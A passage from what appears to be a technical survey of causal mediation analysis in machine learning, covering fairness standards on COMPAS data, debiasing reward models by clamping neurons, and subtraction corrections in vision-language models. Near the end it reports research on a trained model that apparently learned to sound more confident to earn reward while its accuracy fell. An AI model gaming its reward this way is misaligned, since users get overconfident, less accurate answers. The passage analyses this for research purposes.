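The researchers also split the effect of race into two parts. Write x for the original record and x′ for the counterfactual one. Their formulas are:

- TE = P(x′) − P(x)
- NDE = P(x′, with layer 10 as it was for x) − P(x)
- NIE = P(x, with layer 10 as it was for x′) − P(x)

The mediator is the activation at layer 10, so the direct effect is the part of race's effect on the prediction that bypasses that layer. Steering mainly reduced the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings.

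Anderson and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly through the direct effect of race "rather than effects mediated by correlated features". That would be a finding about a different mediator, the other columns of the table. The formulas support only the first reading, and an invented model shows how much the two readings can differ.

Suppose a model's score is 2R + P, where R is 1 for one race and 0 for the other, and P is the number of prior offences. The counterfactual record changes R from 0 to 1 and P from 1 to 4, so the score rises by 5. Relative to prior offences, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 3. The split relative to a layer depends on what that layer carries:

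| Mediator | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 2 | 3 |
| A layer that carries only R | 3 | 2 |
| A layer that carries only P | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the "direct" effect comes entirely through prior offences. A correction that reduced it would have weakened the path through a correlated feature, the opposite of what the conclusion suggests. The conclusion's reading cannot apply to the flipped records, because no other column changed. Any effect measured on those records is direct with respect to the other columns, whichever part of the network carries it.

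The pattern is also odd if the correction works by removing race from layer 10. If that layer no longer carried race, inserting its activation from the counterfactual run would change nothing, so the indirect effect would fall to zero and any remaining effect would be direct. Anderson and colleagues found nearly the reverse. A drop in the direct effect, which bypasses layer 10, fits better with a general weakening of the later steps.

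It is also unclear what their patch replaced. They describe the activations as the running sum after layer 10. If they had replaced that whole sum for the record being predicted, no effect could have bypassed it, and the direct effect would have been zero by construction, as it was for all of GPT-2's neurons at the profession word. But they did measure a direct effect, so the patch probably covered only part of the sum.

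The split that the conclusion describes requires only edited records, not access to activations. The researchers already had the records for the direct and total effects. For the indirect effect, they could restore the original race in each language-model record.

### A zero total effect, or only some closed paths

Even an accurate measurement of the effect would not settle how much of it a developer should remove. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the strictest answer in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if, for a person with given features, its predictions would have the same distribution had the person belonged to another group. To check this, an analyst infers the person's background factors from the record, changes the group, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The total effect must be zero for each set of features, so a predictor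 fails if its effects on different people only cancel on average.

The simplest way to comply is to use only features that the protected attribute does not influence. Leaving out the attribute itself is not enough, as one of their examples shows. An insurer wants to predict accidents, which depend on aggressive driving, U. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let A be 1 for that race and 0 for others, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U.

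| Insurer's prediction | NDE of race | NIE through car colour | TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X − A | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first insurer ignores race and overcharges this group. The second uses race to correct for the preference, which leaves only U, so equally careful drivers pay the same. The first insurer's model would pass a test that only flips race, and the second's would fail. Steering the second model until flipping race had no effect would turn its fair prediction into the unfair one.

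Other researchers think that requiring a zero total effect can be too strict. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mainly in one sex, where a model that ignored every consequence of sex would be worse at diagnosis without being fairer.

*Path-specific fairness* forbids only some of the causal paths from a protected attribute to a decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) uses the example of college admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments, though their rate within departments was slightly higher than men's. If we accept department choice as a legitimate reason for the gap, it is a *resolving variable*, and discrimination means any path from gender to the decision that no resolving variable blocks.

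Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points. A sceptic objects to every path unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with the benevolent view accepts every path unless it runs through a *proxy*, such as a name, that should not affect the decision. They therefore disagree about any feature that nobody has classified as a resolving variable or a proxy.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) turns the idea into a training constraint. The analyst lists the unfair paths, then fits the model to the data as well as possible while keeping the effect along those paths within chosen limits. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) applies the standard to individuals. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*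 (2022) notes that this standard becomes counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair.

### Prior offences under each standard

These standards lead to different conclusions on the COMPAS data. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) estimates how recorded reoffending and the risk scores from Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS tool, would change for white defendants if they had been non-white. The mediators are prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the current charge. The figures are in percentage points, and the totals follow from Pearl's identity.

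| | Direct effect | Through criminal record and charge | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Northpointe's scores | 6.0 | 7.7 | 13.7 |

Counterfactual fairness would require the 13.7 to be zero. Race affects the number of prior offences in this causal graph, so a model could use the count only if something else cancelled its dependence on race.

A path-specific standard that accepts a criminal record as evidence would require only the 6.0 to be zero. Nabi and Shpitser treated prior convictions as acceptable evidence, for illustration, when they trained their own model on the COMPAS data. Without a constraint, being African-American directly multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding that multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

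They also estimated a direct effect of race on Northpointe's own scores, with an odds ratio of 2.1, although Northpointe's tool does not use race. They treated only prior convictions as a mediator, so any influence of race through the tool's other inputs, such as family history and social status, counts as direct.

Plečko and Bareinboim also argue that a permitted path should influence the prediction only as much as it influences the real outcome. By this rule, a criminal record could raise Northpointe's scores by 5.1 points, its estimated effect on the real outcome, but not by 7.7, its estimated effect on the scores. The evidence that the effect on the scores exceeds the limit is fairly weak, since the 95% intervals, 3.8 to 6.3 and 6.2 to 9.3, overlap slightly.

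None of these rules requires the two groups to have equal average scores. Non-white defendants in these data also differ from white defendants in age and sex, in ways that race does not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute a further 3.8 points of the gap in Northpointe's scores to these differences, which are not part of the total effect.

### When a mediated path is legitimate evidence

The argument for using prior offences is that they predict reoffending, but the data record arrests rather than offences. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, point out that US police concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods, often ones with many non-white and low-income residents. Race can then affect both the number of prior arrests and the chance of another arrest, even without any difference in behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The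 Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They conclude that COMPAS is an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased measure of reoffending.

Suppose people in two groups have each committed four offences, and police catch group B twice as often:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
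| Past offences | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of arrest for each offence | 25% | 50% |
| Prior arrests | 1 | 2 |
| Expected rearrests after one more offence | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A model that predicts 0.25 rearrests for every prior arrest is exactly right for both groups. It has no direct effect of group, and it satisfies Plečko and Bareinboim's limit because the path has the same effect on the prediction as on the recorded outcome. But it rates group B as twice as risky as group A for the same behaviour. To estimate offending correctly, the model would have to give each group B arrest half the weight of a group A arrest. It would then have a large direct effect of group and a total effect of zero, like the second insurer.

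We can treat a mediator as evidence only if the same value means the same thing in each group. Arrests fail this condition, because two arrests imply eight offences in group A and four in group B. More arrest data cannot reveal this, because the outcome is distorted in the same way as the mediator. For the infection model, doctors can use a urine test to check whether children of different races with the same temperature and history have the same infection rate. If they do, those features are sound evidence even if race influences them, and removing only the direct effect is a reasonable goal.

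Evidence that predicts accurately may still be unfair to use. Nabi and Shpitser describe a construction firm that considers applicants' strength and number of children. Gender influences both, and both might help predict how long someone stays in the job. They accept the strength test for construction work, though not for accounting, and reject using the number of children because bearing children should not harm a woman's career. Chiappa and Isaac see a similar problem in college admissions, where more women may be rejected because of the departments they choose. This could be fair if we consider only the college's responsibility, but unfair if society had discouraged women from applying to other departments. They warn that a dataset alone may not be enough to decide such cases.

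A single feature can also mix good evidence with bad. A conviction for robbery and an arrest for possessing marijuana may differ greatly in how much they depend on policing, but TabPFN receives a feature that combines both in one count of prior adult offences. Flipping race leaves that count unchanged, and a propagated edit can change only its total, so neither can separate the part that reflects behaviour from the part that reflects where police looked for crime.

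## Cancelling an unwanted path in reward models and multimodal models

Two kinds of correction try to cancel a path from a concept to the prediction that the developer considers unacceptable, while keeping the other paths. Both work while the model runs, without changing its weights. The correction for reward models blocks the effect that passes through a mediator and keeps the direct effect, whereas the one for models that combine images and text subtracts a direct effect and keeps the mediated one.

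### Clamping style neurons in a reward model

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model to give answers people prefer. If r(x) is the score of an answer x to a given prompt, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer x1 to answer x2 is σ(r(x1) − r(x2)), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Many reward models overvalue answers that are long or heavily formatted.

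Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to correct this for five style cues: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Record each neuron's activation at the end of the answer.
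2. For each cue, calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the cue.
3. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
4. Choose k for each cue from seven values between 50 and 5,000. There are 16,807 combinations, so the researchers tried 100 of them with a search algorithm.
5. When scoring new answers, set every selected neuron to its median over the 500 examples.

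They applied this to two reward models, FsfairX with 7 billion parameters and GRM with 2 billion. The search selected about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX (0.085% of the total) and 21,500 in GRM (1.7%).

The mediator, m, is the set of selected neurons. An ordinary comparison of two answers gives the total effect (TE) of replacing one with the other, and the corrected comparison gives the controlled direct effect (CDE), with the neurons held at m*:

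TE = r(x1, m(x1)) − r(x2, m(x2))

CDE = r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*)

The cause in these formulas is the whole answer, not its length. The CDE therefore keeps every effect on the score that does not pass through the selected neurons, whether it comes from accuracy, clarity or length. It also loses any information besides length that those neurons carry, such as a sign that the answer is thorough.

The selection step has a weakness too, since a neuron can vary with length without affecting the score.

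### The value at which a mediator is held

As with the invented grader, the value at which the mediator is held matters only when the mediator interacts with the rest of the model.

Suppose a reward model gives 4 points for a correct answer and m points for each detail. Here m is the value of a unit that is 0 for short answers and 2 for long ones, with a median of 1. Answer A is short and correct, with one detail, so it scores 4 + m. Answer B is long and wrong, with four details, so it scores 4m.

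| Unit held at | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own value | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 0, its value for A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, the median | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, its value for B | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The first row is the total effect and the others are controlled direct effects. The correct answer wins when the unit is held at 0 or 1, but not when it is held at 2. None of the controlled direct effects is the "true" one, so a report of one should state the value at which the unit was held.

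Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero. In another variant, they gave one answer the activations of the other, which yields a natural direct effect (NDE). Medians worked best on the reward-model benchmarks. Using medians also gives each answer a single score, so any number of answers can be ranked. With the NDE, the winner can depend on which answer supplies the activations, as the second and last rows show.

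Medians also have a drawback. The researchers calculate each neuron's median separately, so the combined activations may not resemble those of any real answer.

### A gap of 17 points before and after

Shinoda and colleagues divided the RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. A reward model that gives too much weight to length should do worse when the better answer is shorter. They compared clamping with two other corrections. A *length penalty* subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character. *Locally weighted regression* estimates how the score varies with length across many answers and subtracts the estimate. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX in per cent.

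| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 17.21 |
| Neurons clamped | 95.25 | 78.02 | 17.23 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 8.33 |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 7.50 |

Clamping left the gap unchanged. The percentages are consistent with 885 pairs in the first group and 1,210 in the second. If so, clamping gained one correct judgement in each. The paper describes the improvement in both groups as debiasing without a trade-off, but for length in FsfairX the improvement is close to zero.

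FsfairX's other benchmark results are no better. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, its accuracy fell slightly, from 49.82 to 49.04, while GRM's rose from 45.68 to 47.59. The researchers suggest that the difference may be because they clamped far fewer neurons in FsfairX.

The gap itself does not measure reliance on length, because the two groups contain different questions. For example, the second group may contain more of a kind of reasoning that FsfairX judges poorly. The second group's questions are not harder for every reward model, since the gap is only 0.60 points for GRM and 1.02 for the 70-billion-parameter INF.

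The length penalty provides better evidence that FsfairX overvalues length. By the same pair counts, FsfairX lost 15 correct judgements in the first group and gained 87 in the second when the penalty was applied. GRM, which had almost no gap to begin with, lost 16 and gained 20. A penalty always favours the shorter answer, so even an unbiased model would shift somewhat in this direction. But FsfairX gained far more than it lost, which suggests that length had been outweighing quality in many pairs, and clamping did not change this.

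### Lengthening a correct answer

Editing the answers gives a more direct test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model rewrite each correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often five other reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

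| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell right from wrong solutions when they were of similar length, but usually chose a verbose solution over a shorter one. The four newer models were biased against verbose solutions. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. A further length penalty would make these four models worse, so a developer needs to know the sign of the effect before correcting it.

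The rewrites also add explanation and context, so the test measures the effect of verbosity as a whole, not of word count alone.

The last column shows the effect of removing a single direction from the final layer. The researchers found this direction by subtracting the average activation for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones, then set the component along it to zero in every answer's activation. If the score is a linear function of the final layer, the verbose and concise solutions used to find the direction must then have the same average score, so only other answers can show whether the correction works.

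On the test questions, the correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions in every model. The gap fell from 25.0 to 6.4 points in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

Locally weighted regression may be less successful than its small gap in FsfairX suggests. In the same study, the method cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many prompts. But a reward model is usually used to choose among answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the method left the four newer models with negative correlations, from −0.065 to −0.228, although three of them had started with positive ones.

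### Gains in later training

Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to train language models. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to prefer and avoid. They then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo also judges which answer is better. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's own preference for long answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

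| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 37.78 | 49.74 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, clamped | 39.49 | 51.19 | 2,345 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.03 | 46.88 | 1,881 |
| GRM | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 |
| GRM, clamped | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 |
| INF (70 billion) | 40.63 | 49.61 | 2,201 |

Clamping raised both win rates, while the length penalty raised one and lowered the other. With clamping, the two small reward models gave results similar to INF's. For Gemma-2-9b-it, clamping also raised both win rates with FsfairX, but with GRM it lowered the ordinary win rate from 57.24 to 56.62. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

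These gains don't show that FsfairX relied less on length. When it chose the training examples, it preferred the longer answer in 63.19% of pairs before clamping and 63.35% after. For GRM, that share fell from 54.85% to 51.71%, and the share of preferred answers with more exclamation marks fell from 67.61% to 61.90%. Clamping may therefore have reduced GRM's reliance on style while improving FsfairX's choices in some other way.

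### Subtracting what the question suggests

In *visual question answering*, a model answers a question about an image. Many early models learned to guess from the question alone. On the first version of VQA, a standard dataset, a model could get about 40% of questions about sports right by always answering "tennis", and about 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes".

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, treat this guess as the direct effect of the question on the answer. The mediator is the evidence the model gets by combining the question with the image. They train the model with a separate branch that receives only the question, and keep that branch at test time to estimate the direct effect, which they then subtract.

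Consider the question "What colour are the bananas?" about a photograph of a large bunch of green bananas. One of their versions multiplies the combined evidence by a weight from the question branch. In this invented example, the evidence has the value 3 for every answer when there is no image:

| Answer | Weight from question | Combined evidence | Full score | Score without the image | Difference |
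|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Green | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large | 0.05 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Score each answer with the question and image. "Yellow" wins because bananas in the training data are usually yellow.
2. Score each answer again with the same question weight, but with the evidence held at 3. This is the guess from the question alone.
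3. Subtract the second score from the first and choose the answer with the largest difference, which is "green".

The difference is the *total indirect effect*, TE − NDE. It includes the interaction between question and evidence, which Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE) leaves out. Here the NIE would rank answers by the combined evidence alone and choose "large", which is true of the bananas but is not a colour. Niu and colleagues want to remove the habit of answering "yellow" while keeping the information that the answer should be a colour. They showed that an earlier method, RUBi, implicitly used the NIE, and that switching it to the total indirect effect raised its accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%.

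That result is from VQA-CP v2, a test set in which the common answers to each type of question differ from those in training. The best version of the new method raised a baseline model's accuracy there from 38.46% to 55.05%. On VQA v2, where the common answers are similar in training and testing, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 60.94%.

The results here also depend heavily on the value at which the mediator is held. A model cannot process a missing image, so the researchers have to assume what the evidence would be without one. Giving every answer the same value produced the 55.05%. Using each answer's frequency in the training data gave 38.06%, and learning a separate value for each answer gave 27.52%, both worse than no correction. In the banana example, raising the value for "green" from 3 to 5 would reduce its difference to 0.5, and the model would answer "yellow" again.

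Subtraction can also go beyond removing the shortcut and favor answers that the question makes unlikely. The best version on VQA-CP v2 adds the branches instead of multiplying them, then takes log σ of the sum. This curve is nearly flat for high sums, so the image adds little to the score of an answer that the question already makes likely. If the image adds 2 points of evidence, the difference is 0.04 for an answer with a question score of 3 and 1.74, about 41 times as much, for an answer with a question score of −3.

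This helps on a test set where the common answers have changed. On yes-or-no questions, this version was right 90.61% of the time on that set, but only 66.24% of the time on held-out questions with the same mix of answers as in training. A model that had only stopped guessing from the question should not do so much better on the changed set.

### Subtraction in newer multimodal models

Current vision-language models have no separate question branch, so researchers run the whole model a second time with a blank or noisy image. In Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, the authors show that a popular method of this kind, visual contrastive decoding, is a softer form of the same subtraction. If Z is the model's score for each possible next word, the corrected score is

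Z(image, question) + α × [Z(image, question) − Z(altered image, question)]

The bracketed term is the total indirect effect. The method adds this term, weighted by α, to the original score instead of replacing the score.

Tang and colleagues tested plain subtraction on Qwen2-VL-7B. On questions where the model had given the same wrong answer with the real image and with altered ones, accuracy rose from 6.11% to 16.35%. The researchers chose these questions because the model had failed on them, so almost any change to its answers would help. Across all the questions, accuracy rose only from 80.58% to 80.73%, and on those that were not multiple choice it fell from 79.27% to 78.43%.

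Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, subtract two shortcuts, one from each kind of input. In a dataset for detecting sarcasm in posts with pictures, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appear in sarcastic posts, so a model may treat them as signs of sarcasm. The researchers mask the meaningful parts of the text and image, leaving only the incidental context, and run the model on each remainder. The corrected prediction is

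p(original) − α × p(image context) − β × p(text context)

Suppose the model gives a post a 60% chance of being sarcastic, the text context alone gives 90%, and the image context alone gives 50%. With α = 0.2 for the image and β = 0.4 for the text, the score for "sarcastic" is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the score for "not sarcastic" is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.26, so the prediction changes to "not sarcastic".

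This raised a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm detection from 86.74% to 87.68% and its F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 85.54 to 86.21. On a sentiment task, accuracy rose from 69.79% to 71.46%, but F1 averaged over the classes fell from 61.15 to 60.68. A larger system that also trains on the masked inputs and learns which posts need correcting reached 88.42% accuracy on sarcasm and 72.08% on sentiment.

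Wu and colleagues choose α and β to maximise F1 on validation data. If "weather" also predicts sarcasm in that data, the search can favour values that leave some of the shortcut in place. The gains therefore show that the subtraction improved predictions, but not how much the model still relies on the context.

### Why neither path is always the shortcut

The three corrections give different names to the path they cancel:

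| Method | Mediator | Shortcut | Effect the method aims to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinoda and colleagues | Neurons correlated with style | Path through the mediator | Controlled direct effect |
| Niu and colleagues | Combined evidence from question and image | Direct path from the question | Total indirect effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Incidental context in the text and image | Path through the mediator | Natural direct effect |

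Which effect to reduce depends on the task. Reducing the direct effect would harm the reward model, because that effect includes whether the answer is correct. In visual question answering, it would be just as harmful to reduce the indirect effect, because this would discard the evidence from the image and keep the guess that bananas are yellow.

The methods in the last two rows also use similar arithmetic. Both subtract a prediction made from part of the input, but the remainder is an indirect effect in one and a direct effect in the other because their causal graphs differ. *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (2025) classifies the contributions of the image, the text and their combination as direct effects. Even within the method of Niu and colleagues, the shortcut would become an indirect effect if we named the output of the question-only branch as the mediator.

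The labels used by Wu and colleagues also depend on the assumption that meaning and context add up without interacting. Subtracting the prediction made from context alone isolates the effect of meaning only if this holds. They list this linearity assumption among their method's limitations.

### Paths that clamping leaves open

Clamping a mediator guarantees only that the mediator no longer varies. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for a long answer, 1 through the neurons to be clamped and 2 through others. After clamping, length still adds 2 points, which is the controlled direct effect of length with those neurons held fixed. Other components may also compensate for the clamped neurons, as in self-repair. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that their mediator may miss a bias spread widely through the network. To measure the remaining effect of length, they would have to lengthen answers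 without changing their quality and score both versions with the neurons clamped.

In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues looked for remaining traces of length. They trained a classifier to distinguish verbose from concise solutions using the final layer's activations, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so the removal left almost nothing that such a classifier could use. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the activations still contained information about length that the reward could use, though this does not prove that the reward still depends on it.

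Training against a corrected reward can also shift a model's behaviour towards a different shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy.

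The penalty therefore caused the damage, but how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model learned to sound confident as another way to earn reward, because expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to score them poorly. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts. A mediation analysis of length in the reward model would not distinguish these explanations, because neither confidence nor factual accuracy has to lie on a path from length to the reward.

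## Training a model to have a chosen effect

The corrections for reward models and multimodal models don't change the models' weights. A developer can instead choose in advance what effect a concept should have, and penalise the model during training whenever the actual effect differs. The developer has to specify which effect this target applies to, because a concept can have the chosen direct effect on a model's predictions and still have the wrong total effect.

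### Matching the slope of an effect

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, introduced such a penalty, called CREDO, for networks that make predictions from tables of features. Experts often know the shape of an effect but not its formula. They may know, for example, that extra rooms raise the price of a house, or that race should not affect a loan decision. CREDO expresses this knowledge as a slope and compares it with the slope of the network's output. For each training example, the penalty is

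max(0, |network's slope − expected slope| − ε)

where ε is a small tolerance. Training minimises the average penalty together with the usual prediction error. If f(t, z) is the output for a concept t and mediators z, the network's slope depends on which effect the developer wants to match:

| Effect | Network's slope |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct | ∂f/∂t, with the mediators as they are in the example |
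| Natural direct | ∂f/∂t, with the mediators at their values under a baseline t |
| Total | ∂f/∂t + Σ (∂f/∂zⱼ × dzⱼ/dt) |

The sum in the last row adds up each mediator's contribution, which is how much the output responds to the mediator times how much the mediator responds to the concept. The controlled direct effect requires only the network, while the other two also require knowing which features are mediators and how they respond to the concept. Kancheti and colleagues estimated these responses with a separate linear regression for each mediator. Their controlled direct effect averages over the mediator values in the data instead of holding the mediator at one value for everyone.

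For the invented grader, constraining the direct effect of length gives a different result from constraining its total effect. If length varies continuously and M = 2C, the score aC + bM has a direct slope of a and a total slope of a + 2b. Requiring a direct slope of zero sets a to 0 but leaves b free. If long answers in the training data still score 5 points more, minimising prediction error will raise b to 2.5, which gives the rerouted grader, 2.5M. Requiring a total slope of zero would permit −2C + M, which penalises length directly.

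### A zero direct effect with a live total effect

One of the 12 datasets in the CREDO study comes from SANGIOVESE, a published causal model of grape growing. The task is to predict whether the yield is above average. Potassium and polyphenols affect the yield only through other variables, so their correct direct effects are zero, but their correct total effects are small and nonzero. The study trained a separate network for each kind of effect. The table compares the error in each network's learned effect with the error under ordinary training.

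| Effect | Potassium, ordinary | Potassium, CREDO | Polyphenols, ordinary | Polyphenols, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | 0.216 | 0.000 | 0.273 | 0.000 |
| Natural direct | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.303 | 0.016 | 0.325 | 0.008 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case, from 82.95% to between 82.10% and 82.75%. CREDO can therefore impose either kind of effect when the causal graph is known. The comparison doesn't show whether the network with the correct direct effect also had the correct total effect.

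For real data without a known graph, the researchers could match only the direct effect. On the Boston Housing data, the network predicts whether homes in an area are worth more than average. The researchers penalised the direct effects of two sensitive features, the proportion of Black residents and the proportion of residents the dataset calls "lower status". The group gap below is the difference between groups in how often the network predicts a high value.

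| Training method | Accuracy | Group gap | Direct effect, Black residents | Direct effect, "lower status" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.23% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| CREDO | 86.27% | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Grid search | 86.50% | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 77.50% | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

With CREDO, the direct effect of the proportion of Black residents disappeared, but a gap of 0.66 remained. The gap also reflects the other sensitive feature and anything correlated with either feature, so it is not a total effect. Exponentiated gradient, a standard method for fair classification, produced the smallest gap but nearly doubled the direct effect of race. As with the fair car insurer, a direct effect can offset an indirect one.

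On COMPAS, the direct effect of being African-American fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The ratio between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, where 1 means equality, rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. Race takes only two values in these data, so penalising the slope at those values doesn't rule out a jump between them. A developer should still flip race and compare the predictions to check for one.

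CREDO enforces whatever slope the expert supplies, even if it is wrong. In a test where the true slope was 2, networks trained with assumed slopes from 1 to 3 had accuracies between 86.35% and 87.60%. The true slope did best, but a slope of 1 still gave 86.95%, almost the same as the 87.00% from ordinary training. A wrong slope is therefore hard to detect from accuracy, even though Kancheti and colleagues use accuracy to choose the slope when an expert knows only the direction of an effect.

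### Adding causal connections between the inputs

In an ordinary network, changing one input does not change the others, so all its effects are direct. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) added connections between the inputs to match a causal graph. In their example, a model predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Fairness may require that status have no direct effect on the prediction, while allowing an effect through education and job role. With the added connections, changing status inside the model also changes education and job role.

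Each training pass has two phases. In the first, the network trains on the real inputs with the added connections frozen. In the second, it receives only the inputs that have no causes in the graph, computes the others from them, and trains all its weights. The loss in the second phase is

prediction error + λ × Σ (actual input − computed input)²

The second term keeps the computed inputs close to the real ones. This method preserves indirect effects but does not set the direct effect to a chosen value, so a developer who wants status to have no direct effect would still need a penalty such as CREDO's.

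Reddy and colleagues compared the total effects their networks learned with reference values. The table gives the average error across the inputs.

| Dataset | CREDO | Connected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Auto-MPG (fuel economy) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 1.05 | 0.22 |

The lung cancer result of 0.54 is uncertain, with a reported spread of 0.33. For Auto-MPG, the researchers drew the graph themselves and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5, so this result measures agreement with their graph. Prediction quality was similar for both methods.

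The synthetic data have three inputs, W, Z and X:

- Z = W/2 + noise
- X = −W − Z + noise
- Y = X³ + log(Z²) + noise

W affects Y only through Z and X, so its total effect is entirely indirect. Connecting W to the other inputs halved the error in its total effect, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the reported error in its indirect effect was 3.09. Unless the two errors are on different scales, the network must have got the total nearly right by learning a large direct effect of W that offset the error in the indirect one.

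### Indirect effects through several mediators

The third method treats many concepts as mediators at once, so it needs a way to divide the indirect effect among them. Path-specific effects would do this, but they require knowing how the mediators influence one another. In 2017, Vansteelandt and Daniel proposed *interventional indirect effects* as an alternative. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) explains that these effects are well defined even when the causal direction between mediators is unknown.

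For a concept that changes from 0 to 1, the effect through mediator Mⱼ is

IEⱼ = E[Y(1, Mⱼ(1), others(0)) − Y(1, Mⱼ(0), others(0))]

Each Mⱼ value is a random draw from those that occur under the given condition, taken independently of the other mediators. Only Mⱼ changes between the two terms. The total effect is then

TE = DE + Σ IEⱼ + IE_μ

where DE is the direct effect and IE_μ is whatever remains.

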